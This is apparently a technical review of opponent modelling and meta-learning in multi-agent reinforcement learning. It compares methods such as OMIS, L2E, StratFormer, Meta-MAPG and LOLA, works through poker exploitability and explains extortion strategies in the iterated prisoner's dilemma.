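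The OMIS paper doesn't report the learning rates, number of gradient steps or batch sizes for Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG, although it describes such methods as unstable without careful tuning. Every method had 4,000 training steps, which may favour OMIS because its supervised training started from the play of ten trained specialists, while policy-gradient methods must learn from rewards. Al-Shedivat and colleagues had warned that Meta-PG was unlikely to work with sparse rewards.

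Comparing each gradient agent's return before and after its updates would have shown whether the updates did harm or the starting policy was already poor. Large differences in return between opponents don't distinguish these cases, because even an agent that never adapts will do better against some opponents than others. Earlier work on MAML found that gradient steps can lower returns, so harmful updates are a plausible explanation, but this experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

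OMIS's search gave it another advantage. In Overcooked, it could use the game's true rules to simulate up to 72 steps for each real one, or up to 28,800 steps over a 400-step episode. When the researchers replaced the true rules with a model learned from the training data, OMIS lost some performance but still generally outperformed the other methods. Nobody tested whether Meta-PG would have benefited from a similar search.

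The researchers varied the time between switches only for the two versions of OMIS, and only up to 20 episodes. In the sumo matches, ordinary continued training became competitive at about 50 episodes per opponent. The comparison therefore covers the conditions in which gradient methods have the least data, and doesn't show what happens when an opponent keeps the same policy for hundreds of episodes.

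No opponent in the contest learned from the agent, so the contest did not test Meta-MAPG's main feature. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that OMIS might struggle against opponents that keep learning. The contest included a method designed for such opponents, from *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021). It simulates how the opponent might reason and improve, because a model fitted only to past behaviour always lags behind a learning opponent. OMIS's three-episode window should cause a similar lag.

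The experiment supports choosing a transformer with search over Meta-PG or Meta-MAPG, as configured here, when a familiar kind of opponent switches policy every few episodes. It doesn't establish the researchers' broader conclusion that fine-tuning is inherently unstable, though that view is common. For example, *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a study of negotiating language models, calls repeated fine-tuning "data-hungry" and imitates the opponent in context instead.

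### Successors in 2025 and 2026

No independent team appears to have repeated the contest, but the group behind OMIS has tested some of its components. In *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* (2025), Jing, Li and colleagues used the same three games to test a transformer that reads a segment of the opponent's previous episode and doesn't search. They compared it with a policy that imitates the best responses but ignores the opponent's history, a baseline without adaptation that the OMIS contest lacked.

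Three older opponent-modelling methods beat this baseline in training but often did worse than it against unseen opponents that switched policy every ten episodes, so trying to adapt had made them less reliable. The new transformer beat the baseline in both cases, which is better evidence for in-context adaptation than OMIS's win with search. The experiments did not include Meta-PG or Meta-MAPG.

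They also replaced the fixed set of training opponents with a growing one. Their program trains opponents to be strong and rewards each for behaving differently from the others. It then selects a sample that ranges from weak to strong. Training on these opponents generally gave better results against unseen ones than training on scripted opponents or ones from ordinary self-play. As the set grew from 6 to 42 opponents, the transformer improved steadily, while some of the older methods got worse in the chase. A larger set reduces the difference between an unseen opponent and the most similar training opponent, though that difference may still be large.

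TAO and OMIS both learn from an agent that plays nearly the best response, but real records are seldom that good. Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Opponent Modeling with Truncated Q-driven Instant Policy Refinement*, found that methods of this kind lose much of their performance when the recorded agent played poorly. To correct for this, they learn the value of each action from the records, looking only a limited number of steps ahead, and override the policy when that estimate seems trustworthy. This improved all the methods they tested. Estimates covering the whole episode often failed badly, because distant rewards are harder to predict. The paper also shows that looking too few steps ahead can miss important rewards, so the best number of steps depends on the game.

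Other researchers have changed how the agent represents its opponent. In *Planning with Quantized Opponent Models*, by Yu, Su and Lu, the agent learns a small set of opponent types, keeps an explicit probability for each during play, and uses these probabilities to guide a search. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) question choosing in advance what the agent should predict, such as the opponent's next action. They found that the most informative signal depends on the task. In the chase, for example, it might be more useful to know which way the predators are trying to drive the prey than where each predator will step next.

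OMIS's search also needs a game with no hidden information, because every simulation starts from the complete current state. In poker, the agent doesn't know its opponent's cards, so this kind of search would usually have to start from a guess.

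## Poker against weak players

Much of the research on exploiting weak players uses Leduc Hold'em, a poker game small enough for a computer to solve. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one private card. They bet in steps of two chips, the dealer turns up a shared card, and they bet again in steps of four. If nobody folds, a player whose card pairs the shared card wins. Otherwise, the higher private card wins.

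An equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against anyone, provided the players take turns going first, but it can win far less than is possible against a weak player. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) compared equilibrium play with perfect best responses to a set of simple players. Against a "maniac", which tries to raise 95 per cent of the time whatever it holds, equilibrium play earned 0.37 chips a hand and the best response earned 2.37. Against a "nit", which folds most weak cards, equilibrium play earned 0.03 and the best response 0.60.

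A best response is risky because the agent may have misjudged its opponent. A maniac often raises with weak cards, so calling its raises with mediocre cards makes money. The same calls lose money against a nit, which usually raises only with strong cards.

### Measuring the risk

Exploitability puts a number on this danger. For a strategy σ, it is

ε(σ) = (the most any opponent can win per hand against σ) − (what that opponent wins at equilibrium).

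In matching pennies, the equilibrium payoff is zero, and an agent that plays Heads with probability p loses an average of |2p − 1| per round to a best-responding opponent. This loss is the agent's exploitability. It is 0 if the agent plays Heads half the time, 0.68 if it plays Heads 84 per cent of the time, and 1 if it always plays Heads. Against an opponent with q = 0.8, these three policies earn an average of 0, 0.41 and 0.60 per round, so the gain rises in proportion to exploitability.

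Leduc poker offers a better trade-off, because some deviations from equilibrium win a lot from a weak player while making the agent only slightly exploitable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured this with restricted responses. A restricted response is the best strategy against an opponent that follows the agent's model of it with some probability and otherwise plays to beat the agent. With that probability set to one half, the restricted response to a player that calls far too often gained 46 per cent as much as the best response and was 6 per cent as exploitable.

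The best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable strategy plotted. An ideal adversary could beat it by 3.01 chips a hand. A best response exploits its opponent as much as possible, even when that gains almost nothing. In matching pennies, the best response to q = 0.51 is to show Heads every time, which earns only 0.02 a round and is as exploitable as a strategy can be.

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define safe exploitation as exploiting an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. Li and Huang allow a small, fixed risk instead. Their program computes the exploitability of each new strategy before playing it, and rejects any strategy whose exploitability is above 0.15 chips a hand. Towards the end of 800-hand matches against 24 weak opponents, it earned 0.21 chips a hand more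 than equilibrium play, while perfect best responses would have earned 1.17. Against an adversary that recomputed its best response whenever the program changed strategy, the program lost about 0.01 chips a hand with the limit and 1.79 without it.

The program also needs strong evidence before it deviates from equilibrium. It takes roughly 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent makes a play 28 per cent of the time when the equilibrium frequency is 10 per cent. A simple test at two standard errors would need about 25, but the program monitors 30 such frequencies throughout the match and must keep false alarms rare across all of them. Against 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread out, it found something to exploit in one within 800 hands and in seven within 5,000. A meta-trained agent can deviate sooner because it has learned which weaknesses are common, but it then depends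 on the training population resembling the opponents it meets.

### L2E: a few gradient steps from a prepared start

*L2E* (Learning to Exploit; Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained a starting policy that could exploit a new opponent after a few gradient steps. It used MAML with opponents as the tasks. The inner loop adapts the policy to one opponent, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights to maximise the total return after adaptation across all the training opponents. The main addition to MAML is a way to generate the training opponents automatically.

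The first step is to train an opponent that is hard to exploit. The starting policy takes a gradient step against this opponent, and the program then changes the opponent to win more against the adapted policy. Repeating this exposes weaknesses in how the policy adapts. Suppose a matching-pennies agent starts with a weight of 1, which favours Heads, and takes one exact gradient step with step size 10. The hardest opponent for it shows Tails about 56 per cent of the time. This bias is too small for one step to reverse the agent's preference for Heads, so the agent still loses about 0.03 a round after adapting.

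The program then generates opponents that play differently from one another. Each new opponent maximises

(its return against the starting policy) + weight × (its difference from the most similar existing opponent).

The program measures the difference between two opponents by recording games by each and scoring how similar pairs of games are, from 0 to 1. It finds the average similarity within each opponent's games, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average similarity between one opponent's games and the other's. The difference is zero if the two opponents play alike. If games by the same opponent score 0.8 and games by different opponents score 0.3, the difference is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0.

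Wu and colleagues tested the result against five players in Leduc poker. The "rock" plays according to the strength of its hand, and the "oracle" cheats by looking at the agent's card. The table shows average returns after three gradient steps. The unprepared agent started from random weights, and the explicit model method fitted a model of the opponent and trained a best response to that model.

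| Method | Random player | Always calls | Rock | Equilibrium | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2E | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.38 | −0.03 | −1.15 |
| MAML | 1.27 | −0.23 | −1.42 | −0.77 | −2.93 |
| Unprepared agent | 0.07 | −0.22 | −0.77 | −0.42 | −1.96 |
| Explicit model | 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.36 | −1.82 |

L2E did best against every player except the random one. The MAML agent had trained against handwritten and randomly generated opponents, which probably explains why it did so well against the random player. The MAML agent did worse than the unprepared agent against the rock, the equilibrium player and the oracle. Since L2E and MAML adapt in the same way, the gap between them mostly reflects the opponents they trained against.

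The table lacks a useful baseline, equilibrium play. In Murgoci and colleagues' calculations, it earns 0.66 chips a hand from a random player and 0.64 from one that always calls, while best responses earn 2.38 and 1.47. If the two papers' scales match, L2E won about nine-tenths of the most it could have won from the caller, but it earned less from the random player than equilibrium play, which never adapts. The scales look similar, since an untrained policy lost 0.74 a hand to Wu and colleagues' equilibrium player, close to the 0.66 that a random player loses in Murgoci and colleagues' calculations.

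A test in rock-paper-scissors suggests that the safest starting policy may not be the quickest to adapt. L2E's starting policy settled close to the equilibrium, which plays each move with equal probability, but not exactly on it. Against an opponent that always chose Rock, three gradient steps brought it close to always choosing Paper. A network trained to copy the exact equilibrium adapted much more slowly. Many settings of a network's weights produce nearly the same policy, and meta-training searches for one from which a small gradient step changes the policy a lot.

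Three gradient steps can still require many hands, because each step averages over a batch of games. These results therefore don't show whether L2E could adapt within fifty hands.

### StratFormer: reading the opponent's record

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained a transformer to exploit opponents in Leduc poker while its weights stay fixed. The transformer's input has one token, a list of 25 numbers, for every decision by either player. Nine of the numbers describe the current hand as the agent sees it, including its card, the shared card and the pot. Another marks whose turn it is.

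The remaining 15 are the opponent's rates of folding, calling and raising so far, measured overall, in each betting round, when facing a raise and when not facing one. If the opponent has faced 20 raises, folding to 2, calling 15 and re-raising 3, the three rates for that situation are 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15. Ordinary code calculates these rates, so the transformer doesn't have to work them out from past hands.

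The network first learns to imitate equilibrium play, without the counts, until it picks the same action 96 per cent of the time. Training then has two phases. In the modelling phase, the agent plays the equilibrium strategy with occasional random actions, and the network learns to predict the opponent's next action. In the exploitation phase, the agent plays its own policy, and the network learns to move towards the best response. The policy's loss on each decision is

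λ × (error in matching equilibrium play) + (1 − λ) × (error in matching the best response).

The weight λ ties the agent's caution to the opponent's exploitability ε:

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40).

The weight on equilibrium play is 0.35 against an equilibrium opponent (ε = 0) and 0.22 against one that deviates mildly (ε = 0.15). When ε is 0.40 or more, the weight is zero and the network learns only the best response. The 50 training opponents had ε values spread roughly evenly between 0.15 and 1.26, so the weight was zero for about three-quarters of them.

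The training program has the exact value of ε, but at test time the agent has to infer from the history how far to deviate. The weight also doesn't depend on how much evidence the agent has. Even in the first hand against a maniac, the training target is the best response to that maniac, although the agent has no evidence yet about its opponent. With an empty history, the network can only learn a blend of the targets for different opponents, much as OMIS's actor does, and that blend isn't guaranteed to be safe.

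### What StratFormer gained and lost

The test opponents had six styles, each in a mild and a strong version. The table shows how much more StratFormer earned than equilibrium play on the same deals, in big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand.

| Opponent | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Maniac | +0.173 | +0.821 |
| Loose and aggressive | −0.020 | +0.193 |
| Passive | −0.058 | +0.139 |
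| Tight and passive | +0.071 | +0.046 |
| Nit | −0.021 | +0.084 |
| Over-caller | −0.171 | +0.013 |

StratFormer's average gain was 0.106, but most of it came from playing the strong maniac. Its average gain against the other eleven opponents was about 0.04. Perfect best responses would have gained about 0.46 on average across all twelve, so StratFormer achieved a little under a quarter of that.

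Some of the smaller gains may be noise. Caen and colleagues calculated their 95 per cent intervals from three trials per opponent, but used a multiplier meant for large samples. With the correct multiplier for three trials, the intervals are about 2.2 times as wide, and only five gains and the loss to the mild over-caller remain clearly different from zero.

StratFormer struggles against players that call too much, even though the usual response is to stop bluffing and the running counts show the calling rate directly. It gained only 0.013 of a possible 0.53 against the strong over-caller, and Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against the mild one. They conclude that an accurate model of the opponent isn't enough if the policy doesn't learn how to use it.

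Against an equilibrium opponent, StratFormer earned 0.050 less than equilibrium play did. Caen and colleagues take this as a sign of near-equilibrium safety, but the evidence is weak because an exploitable agent can also break even against equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, an agent that always shows Heads does so, yet anyone who notices the habit can beat it every round. Caen and colleagues also argue that training against equilibrium encourages safe play because the best response to equilibrium is equilibrium itself. But equilibrium is only one of many best responses, and most of the others are exploitable. StratFormer's training target is also a single best action at each decision, whereas safe poker often requires mixing between actions.

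The test opponents were held out but in-distribution, because they came from the same generator as the training opponents, with different random seeds. The generator changes the equilibrium strategy only at decisions where that strategy already mixes between actions. Each of those actions does equally well against an equilibrium player, so equilibrium play earned almost nothing from any of the 12 opponents. It earned about 0.4 to 0.5 chips a hand against Murgoci and colleagues' players, which make outright blunders, so an adaptive agent must earn more than that against them to improve on equilibrium play.

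### Attention or counts?

StratFormer's running counts could account for much of its adaptation, even without attention. In matching pennies, an ideal agent needs to remember only the difference between the number of Heads and Tails played. Similarly, a simple network that saw only the latest StratFormer token could tell a maniac from a nit by how often the opponent had raised. The counts also cover the whole encounter, while the transformer was trained on runs of 250 hands and can take in at most about 375.

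Caen and colleagues removed or changed one part of the system at a time, but these ablations don't settle the question. Dropping the tokens for the opponent's turns halved the average gain to 0.051, but it also changed how the network learned to predict the opponent. Giving the prediction task less weight cut the gain to 0.061 and increased the loss against equilibrium to 0.283. Training for best responses without separate phases gained 0.102, almost as much as the full system, but doubled the loss against equilibrium to 0.101. Each variant had only one, shorter test, and none removed the counts or hid the past hands from the transformer.

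Caen and colleagues also report averages over 3,000 hands, with no curve showing how the gain changes during a match. Attention might matter most in the first few dozen hands, when the counts are still unreliable, but that would barely affect an average over so many hands.

AlphaExploitem includes the missing kind of test, but for a different agent. That agent is a transformer that learns from reward and reads the cards and actions of past hands rather than hand-built counts. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the past hands from the trained agent, its winnings in Leduc poker fell from 1.10 to 0.54 a hand against training opponents and from 1.16 to 0.52 against unseen ones. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, they fell from 0.38 to 0.09 against training opponents. A transformer can therefore learn to summarise an opponent for itself, but this doesn't show that StratFormer, which is given a ready-made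 summary, does the same.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests StratFormer alongside a method based only on counts. The paper's own method, also called SafeAdapt-Poker, limits how far the agent may deviate from equilibrium over a whole session and returns to equilibrium when the opponent seems to have changed. The table gives gains and losses relative to equilibrium play, and its last column shows how long each method took to become profitable again after an opponent switched style. The figures aren't comparable with those in the StratFormer paper.

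| Method | Gain from weak players | Loss to worst opponent | Exploitability | Hands to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only | 0.048 | 0.069 | 0.088 | 31 |
| StratFormer | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.052 | 18 |
| Unrestricted best response | 0.110 | 0.185 | 0.156 | 45 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 9 |

StratFormer did better than the counts-only method on every measure, which suggests that the network helps. It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from attention, because the counts-only method is a separate, simpler system that also lacks StratFormer's training on best responses. StratFormer was also more exploitable than equilibrium play, which scored 0.016 when Hu and colleagues measured exploitability with the history held fixed.

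### What a fair match would need

Neither StratFormer's evaluation nor Hu and colleagues' main comparison includes an agent that adapts by gradient steps, and Wu and colleagues did not compare L2E with an in-context agent. The closest comparison of the two approaches is in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024), which trained a transformer on records of PPO agents improving against many opponents. In Leduc, with limited interactions, the transformer did better than both PPO from scratch and a policy pre-trained on the same opponents and then fine-tuned by gradient steps. Against randomly generated opponents, the pre-trained policy did even worse than PPO from scratch.

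That result favours in-context adaptation when experience is scarce, but the pre-training was ordinary training on many opponents, which, unlike L2E, didn't prepare the weights for fast adaptation. In a three-player card game, PPO trained from scratch caught up with the transformer after about 500 interactions, so the length of the encounter mattered here too.

A direct comparison would train L2E and StratFormer against the same opponents, perhaps from L2E's generator, and use networks of similar size. Both would also need the same training signal. StratFormer trains on exact best responses, which researchers can compute only in small games, while L2E has to learn from winnings. StratFormer also receives running counts, which L2E's policy could take as input just as easily. Running both agents with and without the counts would separate the benefit of the counts from the benefit of each method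 of adapting.

The test should report winnings after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 hands, including whatever the gradient agent loses while collecting data for its first step. Some opponents should come from a different generator, and at least one should try to exploit the agent's adaptation, as a trained opponent did to an in-context learner in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers should also compute the exploitability of each adapted policy, which is easy in a game as small as Leduc. The comparison should include equilibrium play as well, since adapting is only worthwhile if it earns more.

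## Opponents that learn from the agent

A poker player who starts bluffing more often may teach the opponent to call, which can cost more than the extra bluffs earned. None of the poker or policy-switching experiments could show this effect, because the agent's actions did not affect how its opponents played in later episodes.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which each player picks a number. If the agent picks x and the opponent picks y, the agent earns xy and the opponent earns −xy. As in matching pennies, the agent wants the signs to match, but here numbers farther from zero raise the stakes for both players.

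Each player then takes one gradient step. The slope of the agent's payoff with respect to x is y, and the slope of the opponent's payoff with respect to y is −x, so with a step size of α,

x₁ = x₀ + αy₀

y₁ = y₀ − αx₀.

Meta-training looks for the starting number x₀ that maximizes the payoff after the step, x₁y₁. Raising x₀ by a small amount raises x₁ by the same amount, which increases the payoff by y₁ per unit. It also lowers y₁ by α per unit, which reduces the payoff by αx₁ per unit. The correct slope is therefore y₁ − αx₁. Meta-PG, the method from the sumo experiments, uses only y₁ because it assumes that the opponent changes independently of the agent.

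The table works this out for an opponent that starts at y₀ = 1, with α = 0.75 as in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

| x₀ | x₁ | y₁ | Payoff after the step | Meta-PG's slope | Correct slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.29 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 | −1.06 |
| 1.33 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.56 |

Meta-PG raises the agent's opening number, x₀, to 1.33, which is so large that the opponent's step takes y to zero and the agent earns nothing. With the correct slope, training stops at x₀ = 0.29 and the agent earns 0.81. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern across 200 random samples. Meta-PG's results got worse during meta-training, while the corrected method converged smoothly to a winning strategy.

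The harm from the missing term depends on the training opponents. If each update averages over opponents spread evenly between −1 and 1, both slopes push x₀ towards 0, the best starting point for that group, and Meta-PG only gets there more slowly. The error matters when the opponents are skewed to one side.

### Differentiating through another agent's learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learning rule, LOLA, that takes this influence into account. Let θ and ψ be the weights of the agent and the opponent, and let V and W be their expected returns. An ordinary learner increases V(θ, ψ). A LOLA agent increases V(θ, ψ + Δψ), its return after the opponent has taken a gradient step Δψ = η∇_ψW. Its update is approximately

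change in θ = δ × [∇_θV + η(∇_ψV)ᵀ∇_θ∇_ψW],

where δ and η are step sizes. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, ∇_ψV measures how much the agent would gain from a change in the opponent's weights, and ∇_θ∇_ψW measures how the agent's own weights affect the opponent's step. In the number game these factors are x and −1, so the update is δ(y − ηx), and the second term acts as a brake on large values of x.

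*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that LOLA treats the opponent's learning step as a function of the agent's own weights. Predicting the opponent's next policy and responding to it would leave out this dependence.

LOLA adjusts an agent as it goes along, but doesn't prepare it for its own later updates. Kim and colleagues' method, Meta-MAPG (meta-multiagent policy gradient), does both. Suppose the agent starts with weights φ₀ and the other agent with ψ₀. They play a batch of episodes τ₀, each takes a policy-gradient step, and they play a second batch τ₁ with weights φ₁ and ψ₁. The probability of everything that happens is

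π(τ₀|φ₀) × π(τ₀|ψ₀) × π(τ₁|φ₁) × π(τ₁|ψ₁) × chance,

where each π is the probability that an agent with those weights would make its moves in that batch, and "chance" covers the randomness of the game itself.

A policy gradient multiplies the return by the slope of the log-probability, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The slope with respect to φ₀ of the expected return G in the second batch is therefore the average of

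G(τ₁) × [∇log π(τ₀|φ₀) + ∇log π(τ₁|φ₁) + ∇log π(τ₁|ψ₁)].

The other two factors drop out because neither the chance events nor ψ₀ depends on φ₀. The remaining terms have separate roles:

- **Current policy**, ∇log π(τ₀|φ₀), gives the starting policy credit for the experience it collects.
- **Own learning**, ∇log π(τ₁|φ₁), accounts for how the starting weights affect the agent's own updated policy.
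- **The other's learning**, ∇log π(τ₁|ψ₁), accounts for how the agent's early play changes the policy that the other agent learns.

With more updates, each learning term becomes a sum over all the updates, and the outer loop adds up the returns obtained after each one. Meta-PG has the current-policy and own-learning terms but lacks the term for the other agent's learning, the one that resembles LOLA's correction. In the number game, the own-learning term contributes y₁ and the term for the other agent's learning contributes −αx₁.

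Computing the last term during meta-training requires the other agent's weights, or an estimate of them based on its observed actions. At test time the agent needs neither, because it takes ordinary policy-gradient steps from φ₀ and influences the other agent only through how it plays. Each update continues from the previous weights, so the method also avoids the importance weights that Meta-PG needed in the sumo matches.

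### Results in three kinds of game

Kim and colleagues tested Meta-MAPG with other agents that learned by policy gradient from the same episodes. They compared it with Meta-PG, LOLA-DiCE (an improved version of LOLA), and REINFORCE (a plain policy-gradient method).

The Meta-MAPG experiments on the iterated prisoner's dilemma used 480 starting strategies for the other player, with 40 kept for the final test. Some of these strategies cooperated at least half the time in every situation, and the rest at most half the time. Both players then made seven updates. The agents trained with the three baseline methods defected from the start, which earned high rewards in the first batch but soon led the other player to learn to defect too. The Meta-MAPG agent cooperated at first and began to exploit the other player once that player was trying to cooperate.

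Over the seven updates, Meta-MAPG collected a total reward of 13.8 and Meta-PG 6.1. Against starting strategies that overlapped less with those from training, the totals were 11.1 and 7.6, so Meta-MAPG's lead shrank by more than half. Rewards generally fell when the players had fewer episodes between updates, because this made the updates noisier and harder to anticipate. When Meta-MAPG had to estimate the other player's weights during meta-training, it did worse than with the true weights but still better than Meta-PG.

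Rock-paper-scissors was the purely competitive test of the method. The baseline agents quickly countered the opponent's favourite move, and the opponent responded by moving toward equilibrium play. The Meta-MAPG agent lost slightly in the first two batches and won much more in the next six. It also did better than Meta-PG in games with three and four players, although the advantage of both methods declined as opponents reached the equilibrium sooner.

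In the cooperative test, the agent and a partner each controlled one leg of a half-cheetah robot and shared a reward for running right. Each partner had previously learned to run left, and those in the final test had practised this for longer than any in meta-training. Meta-MAPG did about as well as Meta-PG, and both beat LOLA-DiCE and REINFORCE. Preparing the agent for its own updates still helped, but influencing the partner added little because the shared reward already led the partner to learn what the agent needed.

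These experiments compare only gradient methods. Every agent had a recurrent network, but its memory was cleared between episodes, so the agent couldn't adapt in context from one episode to the next. In *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*, Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) had used a recurrent network to summarise each episode and update a running description of how the opponent was learning. The network predicted the opponent's actions better than a version without this description, but Davies and colleagues didn't train the agent to influence how the opponent learned.

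Kim and colleagues also tried the sumo environment, but they couldn't reproduce the results of Al-Shedivat and colleagues with the default settings. Training was very sensitive to the balance between the shaped rewards, so Meta-PG's success in sumo may depend on details of the reward as well as on the method.

### Steering learners towards a better equilibrium

Many games have several equilibria, and the one that ordinary policy gradient reaches depends on where it starts. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) reinterpret Meta-MAPG and ask whether accounting for the other agent's learning makes a better equilibrium easier to reach.

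One of their games is the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both pursue a stag, but a hunter who doubts the other's commitment is safer catching a hare. The researchers started pairs of learners from 441 combinations of policies. Ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27.0 per cent of these starting points and Meta-MAPG from 42.6 per cent. Every starting point that led to cooperation under ordinary policy gradient also did so under Meta-MAPG.

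Removing one term at a time showed which of them mattered. The table shows how often 100 pairs of learners ended up cooperating.

| Method | Stag hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own learning only | 27% | 8% |
| With the other's learning only | 42% | 32% |
| Full Meta-MAPG | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning term made no difference. At an equilibrium, the slope of an agent's return with respect to its own weights is zero, and so is this term. A change in the other agent's policy can still raise or lower the agent's return, so the other's-learning term can still change the agent's weights. This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that both terms mattered, because they measured rewards while the agents were still adapting, whereas Shcherbinin and colleagues measured where learning ended up.

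A correction that persists at equilibrium may also cause the learners to settle slightly away from any true equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues propose switching the correction off once the learners are close to the equilibrium they want. In the stag hunt this made almost no difference, as cooperation was 42.5 per cent with the switch-off and 41.25 per cent without it.

Their proof that the correction helps applies only near an equilibrium and only if the correction points towards it. The results with neural networks are also weak. In Overcooked, using only the other's-learning term gave the highest average return, 4.77, against 3.10 for the same training method without it. But the median was zero for every method, and one of the 25 runs scored 117, which accounts for nearly all of the 4.77. In a neural version of the prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in defection.

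### How extortion works

The experiments on exploiting an adaptive agent mostly use the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues used these payoffs, with the agent's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies for this game, which they called extortion strategies. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes them as fixed policies that tie the two players' rewards together in a ratio that favours the extorter. The other player still does best by cooperating.

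For example, suppose an extorter cooperates with the following probabilities:

- 0.8 after a round in which both players cooperated
- 0.5 after it defected and the other player cooperated
- 0.3 after it cooperated and the other player defected
- 0 after both defected

Whatever the other player does, the extorter's average over a long game is three times the other's. If the other player always cooperates, the extorter defects in two rounds out of seven and earns 1.29 a round on average, while the other player earns 0.43. If the other player always defects, both soon earn nothing. A player who only follows its own reward will learn to cooperate, and the extorter will get most of the benefit.

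When two such extorters play each other, both average zero, because each one's average payoff has to be three times the other's. Each could do better by cooperating more, since full cooperation with an extorter yields 0.43. If both are learning, both have this incentive, and their attempts to exploit each other can turn into cooperation.

### In-context learners that end up cooperating

Weis and colleagues tested whether this process could start from in-context adaptation alone. They trained small recurrent networks to play games of 100 rounds. Half of a learner's games were against another learner and half against a simple strategy chosen at random. Each simple strategy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from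 the play.

The researchers trained the learners with either A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a critic, or their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the next observation, reward and action. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours moves that lead to higher rewards. The learners came to cooperate with each other under both methods.

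To find out why, the researchers reproduced the process in stages. They first trained a network only against the random strategies, and it learned to find the best response within a single game. Defecting is the best response to a player who ignores the past, but cooperating is best against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Training against varied opponents therefore rewards a network for adapting in context.

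As described earlier, a new agent trained against a frozen copy of this network learned to exploit the copy's adaptation through extortion, making cooperation the copy's best response.

In the next stage, two of these extorters played each other and kept training. Within each game, each player's pressure drew more cooperation from the other. Weight updates reinforced this over many games until both became cooperative.

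The original mixture of opponents combines all these stages. The random strategies force the learners to keep adapting in context, which leaves them open to influence. When learners play each other, this mutual influence leads to cooperation. Part of this was visible within single games before training had finished, as learners tried to extort each other in the early rounds and cooperated more later.

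Two further experiments tested the explanation by removing the need to work out who the opponent was. In one, the learners trained only with each other. In the other, they still met the random strategies but received the opponent's identity at the start, including all five probabilities if it was one of those strategies. Both experiments ended in mutual defection. An agent that knows its opponent in advance doesn't have to adjust to what the opponent does, so the other learner gains little by trying to influence it.

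The result for the last stage is less robust than the others. When Weis and colleagues repeated it with A2C, pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. They attribute this to unstable training.

### What an exploiter can gain

In Weis and colleagues' experiment, the exploiter trained with PPI earned about 0.9 points a round from its frozen opponent. The one trained with A2C earned about 1.25, more than the 1 point it would have earned through mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, its opponent can't have averaged more than 0.5. The A2C exploiter also played irregularly, which suggests to the researchers that it had found a complicated weakness in that particular network.

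The frozen agent was exploitable because it adapted quickly to the best response. Tit-for-tat learns nothing about its opponent, and no opponent can beat it by more than three points over an entire game. But it also misses easy gains, such as those from defecting against a player who always cooperates.

The exploiter's PPI training collected 20,000 games in each of 30 phases, so an ordinary stranger couldn't discover such a strategy during one encounter. But an adversary with a copy of the agent could practise in private, and a strategy that works against one copy will work against every other copy with the same weights.

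Being extorted can still be better than not adapting. In the worked example, the player who gives in earns 0.43 a round, while one who always defects earns nothing. Being exploited in a zero-sum game has no such benefit, because the adaptive agent loses whatever the exploiter wins.

### Gradient learners have the same weakness

Years before the experiments with in-context learners, researchers showed that gradient learners could be exploited. Foerster and colleagues used the same prisoner's dilemma with every payoff lower by 2, so the figures here add 2 to their results. Two ordinary gradient learners earned about 0.01 each per round, because they learned to defect. Two LOLA agents earned 0.96 each, usually by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 and the ordinary learner earned 0.46, still far more than ordinary learners earned against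 each other.

LOLA agents can be exploited too. Foerster and colleagues found that a more elaborate version of LOLA gained nothing against the original, but they warned that an adversary using a broader search might exploit it. Lu and colleagues later built such an adversary, M-FOS. It treats each episode and the learning that follows as one move in a longer game, and learns by trial and reward which policy to play next. It doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule. LOLA looks ahead only one or a few of the opponent's updates, whereas M-FOS trained over 100 of them.

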